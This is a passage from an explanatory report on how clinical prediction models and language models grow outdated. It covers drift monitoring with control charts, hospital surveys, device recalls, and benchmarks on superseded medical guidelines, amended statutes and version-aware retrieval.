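None of these days is unusual by itself. A rule that required a single day to be three standard deviations above average would need 19 flagged patients to raise an alarm. After an alarm, the sum is reset to zero. *Online Meta-Recommendation of CUSUM Hyperparameters for Enhanced Drift Detection* explains that the last day the sum was zero before the alarm is an estimate of when the change began, which here is day 3. A second chart can detect falls in the same way.

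With these settings, a chart of the share of patients with alerts, based on weekly totals from the 24 hospitals, would have raised an alarm by the third week of Covid. A chart of the number of alerts would have taken until the fourth week, because the hospitals had fewer patients. Michigan's hospital, which relied on its nurses' complaints, also acted in the fourth week.

Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, tested CUSUM charts on a public collection of breast images. They tracked the share of tests that a cancer-detection model classified as negative, which can be measured without confirmed diagnoses. When an abrupt drift moved this share by 1.5 standard deviations, the chart raised an alarm after an average of five days. False alarms came about 293 days apart. A hospital can lower the threshold to catch changes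 sooner, but will get more false alarms.

A drift of 1.5 standard deviations can be large in practice. If a model reads 40 scans a day and normally flags 10% of them, the daily share flagged varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. A drift of 1.5 standard deviations would raise that share from 10% to about 17%. A small hospital might take a long time to notice a smaller drift. The study also tested abrupt changes, whereas ageing is often gradual.

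The flagged share can also change because the patients have changed. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation study, partly accounts for this. It uses information such as age and sex to estimate how likely each scan is to produce a positive output, then charts the difference between actual and expected outputs. An ageing population alone would then not set off an alarm, but an outbreak of pneumonia still could, since it makes more people ill at any given age.

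*Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* describes the use of control charts to monitor a model in clinical use that outlines organs and bones on radiotherapy scans. The charts showed a shift in the results for the humerus, the upper-arm bone, but no other shift or trend that the researchers could link to changed data or to staff relying too much on the model.

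### Outcomes that arrive late or mislead

A hospital may have to wait for the outcome even after the period a prediction covers has ended, because staff must finish coding the diagnoses or a doctor must review the notes to decide whether a patient had sepsis. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, recommends that hospitals monitor the inputs, the predicted risks and the model's confidence in the meantime, and periodically retest the model on new cases.

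Imaging tools often get their labels sooner, because a radiologist reads the same scan. *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection* describes a project that used a language model to help monitor a detector of bleeding in the skull by comparing its results with radiologists' findings. The detector raised 71 false alarms but also found seven haemorrhages that radiologists had missed. In one case a radiologist had accepted a false alarm from the detector, so a monitoring system that treated the radiologist's report as correct would have counted that error as a success.

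Treatment causes a more serious problem because it can prevent the outcome the model predicted. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If nobody acts on the alerts, the hospital records 40 correct alerts. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 cases, it records only 10 correct alerts and 90 false ones. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, and 30 of the alerts recorded as false helped prevent sepsis. A hospital that gets better at responding to alerts could therefore conclude that its model is getting worse. If it retrains the model on those records, the model may learn that the warning signs are harmless.

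Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. An alert may lead a doctor to order tests that reveal a case nobody would otherwise have recorded.

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* adds that a model may use clinicians' actions as inputs. If nurses check a patient's vital signs more often after an alert, and the model uses the number of checks, the alert can raise the next score. The review also warns that comparing outcomes before and after a model is installed can't separate its effect from trends already under way.

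Randomisation solves much of this problem. If a hospital withholds alerts from a random group of patients or wards, it can check the predictions where they had no influence on treatment. But if the alerts save lives, withholding them only to keep the monitoring data clean is hard to justify. Finlayson and colleagues suggest a less contentious option for a model in a new clinical setting: running it silently before clinicians see its output. The resulting score is undistorted, but it covers only the start of the model's service.

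### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a hospital can detect harmful data shifts without waiting for patients' outcomes. The study used the records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. A neural network took 91 inputs, such as laboratory results and blood transfusions, and predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. The study simulated deployment on past records, so doctors could not distort the results by treating patients in response to alerts.

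Their detector is a form of black box shift estimation. It runs the model on a reference group and on newer patients, then compares the two sets of outputs with a statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy. The test estimates how likely a difference that large would be by chance alone. To imitate live monitoring, the researchers repeated the test daily on a moving 14-day window. They had chosen this detector after comparing several on artificial shifts, made by adding noise to the data or swapping features.

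| Change in the data | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and a larger one for younger groups |
| Men compared with women | No |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Changed numbers of BNP and D-dimer blood tests at one hospital | Yes |
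| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| Covid period as a whole | No |
| Covid period in 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The blood-test shifts lowered the AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. After the change in BNP tests, which doctors use to look for heart failure, it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Some of these groups were small, but the results illustrate a warning in *TRIAGE* that a stable average can hide a decline in one group of patients.

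The troponin result doesn't necessarily mean that the detector failed. Finlayson and colleagues name this change as a cause of shift, but the Toronto model may have relied little on troponin. The detector doesn't use outcomes, however, so it would miss the effect of a new drug that halved the death rate among patients whose records otherwise looked the same.

Subasri and colleagues then used detected shifts to trigger further training on recent patients. The best version used the previous 60 days of data, which was long enough to allow for delays in recording outcomes. Updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals and, during the pandemic, better than leaving the model unchanged.

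The reported gain over the locked model is 0.44 in AUROC, which is hard to believe. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 across diagnostic groups. Even if the updated model scored 0.87, a gain of 0.44 would put the locked model at 0.43, worse than random guessing. The number may be a misprint. It is plausible that updating the model improved it, but the study doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much a hospital would gain.

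### How many hospitals check their models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a US national survey. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their health records. Of these, 79% said they had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after installation, 58% had done so for most or all of them, and another 18% didn't know.

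*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 58.1% from the same survey. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* wrongly repeats this figure as the share of hospitals that did any monitoring. Most hospitals that use predictive AI check at least part of it.

It is less clear how well hospitals check their models. In the survey described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, hospitals were asked what proportion of their models had been evaluated on local data. A hospital that tested each model once after installation could give the same answer as one that runs a daily control chart, but only the second would be likely to notice ageing.

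The survey may also make hospitals as a whole look better than they are. Only 51% responded in 2024, and Huang and colleagues found that nonrespondents were more often small, rural and independent. Both analyses weighted the answers to correct for such differences, but weighting can't correct for every difference. For example, hospitals that pay close attention to their software may be more willing to answer questions about it.

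Checking a model is of limited use without a plan for what to do next. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review of models in clinical use, suggests that many had no strategy for updating.

### Recalls and incident reports

A manufacturer recalls a medical device when it removes or corrects a product that breaks the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices had a total of 182 recalls. The recalls were concentrated soon after clearance, with 43% coming within a year. This suggests that ageing is not a major cause of recalls, since recalls caused by ageing should become more common the longer a device has been on the market.

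Lee and colleagues also calculated survival rates, which, unlike this percentage, allow for the many devices that were too new to have had a late recall. After one year 96.6% of devices had had no recall, after three years 93.5% and after five years 91.8%. The rate of first recalls was about 3.4% in the first year, 1.6% a year in the next two and 0.9% a year in the two after that. Devices without reported clinical validation were also more likely to have a recall. Both findings suggest faults that were present at launch. They don't rule out ageing, because vendors may repair ageing models through software updates, and the study left out updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls.

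In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled, typically about 15 months after approval. The most common reported problem, affecting 12 of the recalled devices, was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected. Software problems affected 11 and incorrect output 10. Incorrect output could come from a model that had aged or from one that was poor from the start, and the problem codes don't distinguish between them.

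The FDA's list of root causes for recalls has no category for a change in patients or data, so a recall due to ageing would have to go under another heading. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) attribute 42% of 162 recalls to software design. Manufacturers were still investigating another 23%.

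Incident reports have the same weakness. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. They argue that neither covariate shift nor concept drift fits the FDA's idea of a malfunction. Almost a third of the reports have no event date, so readers can't work out how old the model was at the time, and none of the 943 gives a location.

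One group of reports may involve ageing. Of the 943 reports, 319 concern a system that identifies microbes by comparing samples with stored profiles, and most of those 319 are about misidentified organisms. Babic and colleagues trace many of these errors to gaps in the system's knowledge base. Such gaps could grow as new microbes appear, but the profiles may also have been missing from the start.

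Many hospital models fall outside these records. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic's sepsis tool did not need FDA review, and no formal system tracked its safety across the 170 hospitals and care providers that had installed it. Michigan could switch off the tool's alerts without anyone being required to tell the other users.

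## Tests of language models on facts that have changed

The sepsis alerts and bed forecasts described so far turn a patient's data into a score. A language model also answers questions from the facts in its weights, such as which drug a guideline recommends, and those facts can go out of date even if the patients stay the same. To measure this, researchers collect questions whose right answer changed on a known date, ask a model those questions without giving it any documents, and count how often it gives the old answer. They also have to count the other wrong answers, because a model that has learned nothing about a subject will sometimes give the old answer by chance.

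### Medical evidence and guidelines

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 512 medical questions whose verdicts had changed between versions of a Cochrane review. Cochrane is an international research organisation whose reviews pool the research on a medical question, and it updates many of them as new evidence appears. A 2011 review, for example, found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, while the 2019 version concluded that they may. Asked to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", the models gave the outdated verdict 32.0% to 40.6% of the time.

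This is weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than it looks. A model guessing at random among the three labels would choose the outdated one a third of the time. A model that always answered "Not enough information" would match the old verdict on 46% of the questions but the latest verdict on only 31%, so it would seem badly out of date even if it had memorised no reviews.

Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the latest ones. But all eight had F1 scores (out of 100, combining missed and false labels) between 26 and 35 against the latest verdicts, and guessing would score about 33. The models seem to have stored neither the old verdict nor the new one for most of these questions.

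Across the full set of 16,501 review questions, the average score of five models was lower for reviews from every year after 2016 than for those from any year before. Vladika and colleagues put the models' knowledge cutoffs at 2023, so the cutoffs can't explain a decline that began years earlier. A more likely cause is that older reviews have had more time to spread through websites and later studies. The training text of OLMo 2, which anyone can search, contains the titles of older reviews more often than those of newer ones.

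*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a test that distinguishes outdated knowledge from guessing. Its 721 multiple-choice questions are based on differences between successive guidelines from the same medical society. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible options that match neither guideline, and "I don't know". The table shows the results for five of the models. For each model, the answers not counted in the table were invalid.

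| Model | Current | Outdated | Matches neither guideline | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |

On average, GPT-5 chose the outdated option about ten times as often as each of the two options that matched neither guideline, so its outdated answers reflect old knowledge rather than guesswork. GPT-4o gave half as many outdated answers, but only because it declined to answer more than a third of the questions. When it picked a recommendation, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5.

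The 15.1% figure for GPT-5 covers only questions about recommendations that have changed, so it is not the share of all its medical answers that are out of date. If 5% of a hospital's questions concerned such recommendations, fewer than 1% of the answers would be outdated at that rate, but the hospital would have no easy way to tell which ones.

Accuracy declined roughly linearly with the year of the current guideline, with no sudden drop at the knowledge cutoff. Guan and colleagues, like Vladika and colleagues, suggest this is probably because newer recommendations appear less often in the training text. A model may therefore be unreliable on a guideline published a year or two before its cutoff. It may also get some guidelines published after the cutoff right, perhaps because the trials behind them were already in its training data.

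When the question named an older guideline, as a doctor reviewing a past treatment might do, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidelines. Guan and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with an old and a new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one in the right year in fewer than 4% of cases.

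Search tools did not reliably improve accuracy. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 to Biomni and ToolUniverse, two agent systems that can look up medical papers. Accuracy changed by between −3.15 and +14.14 percentage points. The largest gain was on questions about historical guidelines, where ToolUniverse raised GPT-5 from 37.7% to 51.9%. On current guidelines, ToolUniverse raised GPT-5 from 79.7% to 85.3%, while Biomni lowered it to 76.6%. (The 79.7% starting figure is higher than the 70.7% in the table, apparently because it leaves out invalid answers and "I don't know".) GPT-4.1 changed by about one point in either direction, which could be chance. In one failure the researchers traced, the agent found the right guideline but also collected other web documents and then answered wrongly, which they blame on conflicts between the sources.

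### Amended statutes and overruled precedents

Outdated knowledge is easier to test for in law than in medicine, because an amendment takes effect on a fixed day. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, used a language model to write 697 questions about six German statutes, and legal experts accepted 312 of them. Of the accepted questions, 115 depend on amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024, later than the training data of the two models tested on them.

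In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Before 1 January 2025 the objection had to be in writing and signed, but since then an email has been enough. The experts rejected questions where the old and new rules led to the same result, so a model that correctly applies the old rule will reach the wrong conclusion.

Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 got full marks for the outcome on 40% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Neither got full marks for its legal reasoning on any question. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, which a random guess would get right half the time, so 40% is not evidence of partial knowledge. The researchers had told the models to reply with a set sentence if they lacked the information to answer. Claude did so 22 times and ChatGPT never did.

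When Prior and colleagues supplied the text of the law in force on the date in the question, both models reached the right outcome in 83% to 87% of cases. Ordinary web search raised ChatGPT only to 47% and Claude to 63%. A language model graded the answers and agreed well with a legal expert on a sample of 192.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and apply new law to old events. Courts usually judge a dispute by the law in force when the events took place, so a guarantee from 2016 may fall under rules that the legislature replaced years before the trial. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Half of them cite China's Civil Code, which replaced several older statutes in 2021, and half cite the older laws.

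The researchers gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied. The score is the number of provisions that both the model and the court cited, in the same version, divided by the number that either cited. All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new Code and below 25% on cases under the old statutes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored under 3% on the old-law cases at every level of reasoning effort.

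In separate quizzes, the models told old provisions from new ones with 88% to 100% accuracy and scored above 80% on the rules for choosing between them, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the result. A short hint about those rules raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only to between 10% and 13%.

In the German test the models lacked the new rule, while in the Chinese test they had both rules and used the newer one by default. As it ages, a frozen model that applies the newest law it has learned will misjudge events after the next reform, because it has not learned the new law. It may also misjudge events before the last reform, because it ignores their date.

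How soon outdated legal knowledge becomes a problem depends on how often the law changes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 Thai court decisions, some from as early as 1935, and found that half cite law that Parliament has since amended or repealed. The short-term rate is much lower. In a set of test questions the team based on 2024 statutes, 2.3% of the citations were out of date two years later.

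Many amendments do not worsen a legal model's answers. In one test, 13 open models received the right section of a statute, either in the version that applied to the case or in the current one. With the current version, they scored 0.45 points lower on a ten-point scale for bar examinations when the rule itself had changed, and no lower when only the wording had. Counting amendments therefore overstates how fast a legal model ages.

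Akarajaradwong and colleagues also audited 53 legal benchmarks and concluded that none grades a model on which version of the law it uses, though the German and Chinese tests both do. Most published legal scores still show only how well a model handles a fixed set of texts.

In the United States and other common-law countries, a court can change the law by overruling a precedent. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested models on 236 pairs of U.S. Supreme Court cases in which the later case overruled the earlier one. Given the full text of the later opinion and asked which cases it overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. When asked whether one named case had overruled another, GPT-5 was right 75% of the time and Gemini only 42%, mostly because Gemini answered "unknown".

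The model was given the opinion containing the answer each time, so the test measured reading rather than memory. It shows that a model may miss a change in the law even when it has the document that made the change. GPT-5 was right on 82% of cases from 1954 onwards, but on only 35% of the 17 cases from before 1882.

### Farm advice

There appears to be no published test of how often a language model recommends a pesticide that lost its approval after the model was trained, or follows farm guidance that has since changed. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) names banned pesticides and wrong doses as risks of general-purpose models. It adds that existing fact-checking methods compare answers with Wikipedia, web searches or retrieved text rather than facts verified by agricultural experts.

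The closest work is on systems that keep the rules outside the model. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an advice service for Ghana that checks each new draft against a database of registered pesticides. On 1,240 simulated cases, 94% of its answers complied with the safety rules. The test used one fixed set of rules, so it can't show what happens after a pesticide is withdrawn.

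To save time, the service stores advice that experts have approved and reuses it for similar questions. Reused advice covered about 60% of the simulated workload. Because this advice skips the generation steps, the service could keep recommending a pesticide after its withdrawal unless someone cleared the old entries.

*KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar service for farmers in Bangladesh, which retrieves its guidance from a store of official documents. Fixed rules send questions about certain dangerous chemicals, such as the weedkiller paraquat, to a telephone helpline, but they are not designed to establish the legal status of every product. The researchers inserted 118 wrong doses into answers, and the system caught 114. They did not test the system on advice that had been correct until a rule changed.

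Researchers could build a test like TempoMed-Bench for farming. They could list the approvals that a country withdrew after a model's cutoff, ask the model how to treat the pests concerned, and count how often it recommends current, withdrawn and never-approved products. Until someone does this, the medical and legal results are the best guide, but they may not transfer well to farming, because approvals differ between countries and a small country's register is probably a tiny part of any training text.

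### Old and new facts in the same weights

An outdated answer doesn't always mean that the newer fact is missing. Training text covers many years, so it may contain both the name of a company's former chief executive and that of the current one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for cases in which a model has learned both facts but favours the old one. For a question q, such a case has to meet two conditions:

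P(old | q) > P(new | q)

P(new | q, date) ≫ P(old | q, date)

The first condition means the old answer is more probable when the question stands alone. The second means the new answer becomes much more probable when the question includes a date after the change. The researchers also required the new answer to have a probability of roughly 5% or more per word fragment, given the date, to exclude names the model had hardly learned.

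One study collected 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as heads of government, chief executives and football coaches, and tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on them. All four gave the old name a higher probability than the new one in 53% to 54% of the records. Only 28% to 66% of the records passed the filter for having learned the new name, and in 4% to 10% of those the old name was still ahead. Llama 3.1 8B had the most such cases, with 596, or about one in eight of the records in which the old name was ahead. Old and new facts can therefore coexist in a model, but by this strict definition they account for a minority of the outdated preferences.

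Within the identified cases, putting a short date in front of the question made the new name more probable 61% to 81% of the time. An instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact worked 15% to 42% of the time. Because the researchers had selected these cases for their response to a date, the first result shows that the effect persists when the wording changes, but not that a date would correct most outdated answers.

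Hossain and colleagues also copied the internal state at one layer from a run with a date into a run without one. This alone switched the answer in 72% to 85% of cases. The newer fact was evidently available, and the date affected which of the two names the models gave.

An operator would want to know which questions have this problem, but a detector the researchers trained on the models' internal states had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.66, little or no better than chance. The operator could instead add today's date to every question. In Llama 3.1 8B, this might correct about 8 of every 100 answers for which the model has learned the new name. It would also change some of the others, since adding a date altered 2% to 7% of the answers in records without a conflict. Adding the date can't supply a fact that became true after training.

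### Which year the model treats as the present

Many chat services already state the date in a hidden instruction at the start of each conversation. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested how deeply such a statement affects a model in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They asked the model directly for the current year. They also gave it the opening words "In 2019 there", with different years filled in, and checked whether the most probable next word was in the past tense ("was") or not ("is", "will"). The first year for which the past tense is no longer more probable is the year that the model's grammar treats as the present.

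In 13 models without chat training, the grammatical year was on average within ten months of the real end of the training data. The researchers then told a small chat model, a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights, what the current year was, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. The model named the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but its grammatical year matched the stated year in only six of the 351 cases (1.7%) and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

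The researchers trained the model on text in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount. This changed the year the model named, but mostly did not change the year implied by its grammar. Editing the weights directly could change either year, but no single edit changed both.

These percentages exaggerate the problem for a model in service, because an operator needs to shift the date by a few years, not to 1900 or 2250. When the researchers told the model that it was 2029, its grammatical year was 2029. But the response was erratic, since a stated year of 2041 produced a grammatical year of 2024. The study did not measure whether a mismatch leads to wrong answers about medicine or law. It does show that a model can name the correct year when asked and still write as if another year were the present, so asking a model for the date is a poor check on whether it will reason from that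 date.

### From small open models to frontier models

Both studies of mechanism used open models because researchers need access to the weights to study a model's internal workings. The most capable commercial models are far larger, and their developers keep the weights private. Tests that include both open and commercial models suggest that only some of the findings apply to both.

Larger models clearly store more facts. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were right about 60% of the time, while open models with 7 to 9 billion weights ranged from 4% to 47%. Reasoning before answering hardly changed the two commercial models' scores on this task, although it raised GPT-5.4 from 67% to 91% on the easier question of whether a named version was in force. It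 helped some open models more, and LegalOne-8B, a model trained on legal texts, rose from 25% to 47%. Reasoning may help a model recall what it learned in training, but it can't supply a date that is missing from the weights.

The mistakes of stronger models are also more likely to be outdated answers. In the medical guideline test, outdated recommendations made up 64% of Llama 3.1 8B's mistakes and 84% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 made fewer mistakes overall, but a busy doctor is less likely to notice a wrong recommendation that used to be correct.

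General ability does little to help a model choose the right version of a law. Using the Chinese judgments, Huang and colleagues found almost no link between a model's scores on three well-known reasoning tests and its score on old-law cases. A version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights and no reasoning mode scored highest on those cases, at 29%, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Larger models may even do worse when the documents they are given are wrong. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 questions on how EU laws repeal, extend or otherwise affect one another, and altered details such as dates in the legal texts supplied with the questions. Larger models were more likely to rely on the false versions.

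The two mechanisms are harder to extrapolate. The share of coexisting facts rose from 4% in the smallest of the four models to 10% in the largest, which might mean that bigger models store more pairs of old and new facts that they could mix up. But those models also differ in their training data and cutoffs. The grammatical year shows no steady trend with size. A stated date moved it successfully in 53% of cases for a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights and in 1% for one with 9 billion. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the version with 4 billion weights did better than the one with 27 billion. Applying any of these percentages to a frontier model would be unsafe.

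A model, however large, cannot have learned a statute that a parliament passed after its training ended. ChatGPT-5.1, a commercial model, gave fully correct reasoning on none of the 115 German questions, which is direct evidence of this. Newer models have later cutoffs and would probably do better on the same questions. But an organisation that still runs GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, without current documents gets none of that improvement, and the number of guidelines and laws revised since the model's training keeps growing.

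## Experiments on whether retrieval makes up for old weights

A frozen model can apply a law it never learned if the text of that law comes with the question. In the German test described above, both models reached the right outcome far more often when the researchers supplied the law in force than when the models had to find it by web search. How well retrieval makes up for old weights therefore depends on whether the system finds the right document and how well the model uses it.

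### The case for retrieval

Supporters of retrieval point out that an operator can replace a document in minutes, while retraining a model takes much longer and may cause regressions. Small corrections take especially little work. In *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu (2026) describes an index that records where each passage sits in its source document. If someone changes one word, the software re-indexes only the passage that contains it. In a test on invented policy documents, this reduced the indexing work for a one-word edit by 77%.

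Retrieval also lets readers check an answer, because the software can show which passages the model received, which it can't do when the model answers only from its weights. A doctor, for example, can open the cited guideline and look at its date.

The third advantage is that the weights stay exactly as they were when the operator validated them. However, the operator validated the model together with a search program and a set of documents, and changing either of those can alter the answers as much as changing the weights.

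### How much search helps

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of web search with a suite of tests called TREK. Thirteen models answered 144 questions about fast-changing facts, drawn from three existing collections, with and without search. The table shows seven of the models. A model's reported cutoff is the date given by its developer.

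| Model | Reported cutoff | Correct without search | Correct with search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 34.0% | 64.6% | 30.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | not reported | 16.7% | 40.3% | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | June 2024 | 13.9% | 34.7% | 20.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | January 2025 | 15.3% | 17.4% | 2.1 |
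| Qwen3-8B | not reported | 11.8% | 16.0% | 4.2 |

The models with the earliest cutoffs did not gain the most from search, so search does not simply fill in what old weights lack. GPT-OSS-120B gained ten times as much as Gemma 4 31B, though both used the same search service, Tavily. GPT-OSS's cutoff is seven months earlier, but that can hardly explain a difference of this size. Search did not bring the models level either, as Qwen3-8B with search scored far below GPT-5.4 without it.

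The scores would be higher on everyday questions, because question writers had revised 64 of the 144 questions until leading models consistently failed them. On the easiest of the three collections, GPT-5.4 with search was right 85.7% of the time.

Results depended heavily on the search service. GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, but only 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. Qwen3.8-27B improved with every service. An operator who changes the search provider therefore has good reason to revalidate the system, even if the weights stay the same.

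A simple formula shows how search can make a model worse. Let a be the share of questions the model gets right from memory, b the share of those right answers that retrieval turns into wrong ones, and f the share of wrong answers that retrieval corrects. Then:

accuracy with retrieval = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

*Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (Özer and Yıldız, 2025) measured all three quantities on questions such as which team a basketball player belonged to in a given year. Llama 3.1 70B got 62% right from memory. When it was given passages from a Wikipedia page saved soon after the year in question, it lost 8% of its right answers and corrected 78% of its wrong ones, raising its accuracy to about 87%. Across three models and different sets of saved pages, retrieval spoiled between 8% and 19% of right answers. These models are now old, but GPT-5.4 had the same problem. Its accuracy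 fell from 48.6% to 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, so it lost at least a quarter of its right answers, and more if the searches corrected any wrong ones.

The formula also describes ageing. As the facts change, fewer of a frozen model's answers are still correct, so a falls, and retrieval has fewer right answers to spoil and more wrong ones to correct. When a reaches zero, accuracy equals f and depends entirely on how well the system searches and how well the model reads the retrieved text.

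### Writing the query

A system with a search tool must first decide whether to look anything up. In the German question about the tenant who objected to an eviction notice by email, a model that learned the old rule, which required a signature, may answer at once, much as Llama 3.1 did with the old limits for lead in blood. If it does search, it may look for the signature requirement and find pages that explain the old rule.

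A query can also contain the wrong year. Adding today's date to the instructions should help, but van Adrichem and colleagues found that a stated date changes the year a model names far more reliably than it changes the year implied by the model's verb tenses. Nobody seems to have tested whether this mismatch affects search queries.

In TREK, bad queries and failed searches together played a part in 27.8% of the failures analysed for GPT-5.4 and 23.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so bad queries were not the main problem. When the search had missed necessary evidence, a second model judged whether the queries had asked for it. But the instructions for 113 of the 144 questions told the tested model which year to answer for. Few users specify a year, so mistakes about dates may be more common in practice.

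### Choosing among versions

Many search programs compare texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. This works well for finding texts on the right subject but badly for finding the right version. In Xu's example, a policy changes a period from 30 days to 60. The old and new texts differ only in that figure, so both match a question about the period almost equally well.

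*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine learning library. Version 2.1 added a setting called "bias" to one of its components. When a user asks about this setting in version 2.0, ordinary retrieval ranks the page for version 2.0 last of seven, because the pages for later versions all discuss the setting. The model then describes something that version 2.0 doesn't have.

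The system labels each passage with its document and version. A language model works out which version a question concerns, and the system then searches only that version's passages. It also compares each version with the next and stores a description of every change, because often no single document records when a feature was added. One version contains the feature, the previous one doesn't, and neither mentions the difference.

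The researchers used a language model to help write 869 test questions about software documentation and 547 about five UK Acts of Parliament. They had 355 dated versions of the Acts. The table gives the share of correct answers with GPT-5.4-mini.

| System | Software | UK legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 40.5% | 24.5% |
| Search within the right version | 87.4% | 70.4% |
| The same, with stored changes | 94.4% | 74.8% |

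Xu cites older figures for the same project, 90% compared with 58% for plain retrieval. The gap is wider in the revised paper, which uses new and larger question sets.

Most of the benefit came from filtering passages by document and version label. Stuhlmann and colleagues built a version of the system that did only this, without the database that links versions. It scored 85.5% on the software questions, statistically no different from the linked database without stored changes. An operator with an existing search system could therefore get much of the improvement by labelling documents properly.

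These percentages are a poor guide to how often plain retrieval fails in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately focused the questions on versions. Two of the researchers checked 120 of the reference answers and found two wrong and two partly correct, but no lawyer reviewed the legal questions. The system also needs a fairly complete archive. When the researchers removed about three quarters of the software versions, it identified the exact version in which a change occurred only 19.6% of the time, down from 82.2%. It could still usually identify the two surviving versions between which the change had happened.

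Deleting every superseded document would avoid the confusion, and may be the best policy for a simple advice service. A court or a hospital reviewing past treatment can't delete them, because it needs the rules that applied at the time. It also has to work out which version governs an event from the event's date. VersionRAG doesn't attempt that step for law, where transitional rules may keep an old statute in force for old contracts. The Chinese judgments discussed earlier suggest that models often get this step wrong.

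Another approach is to favour recent documents. In Xu's system, a passage's score depends partly on its age in days:

freshness = 2^(−age / 30)

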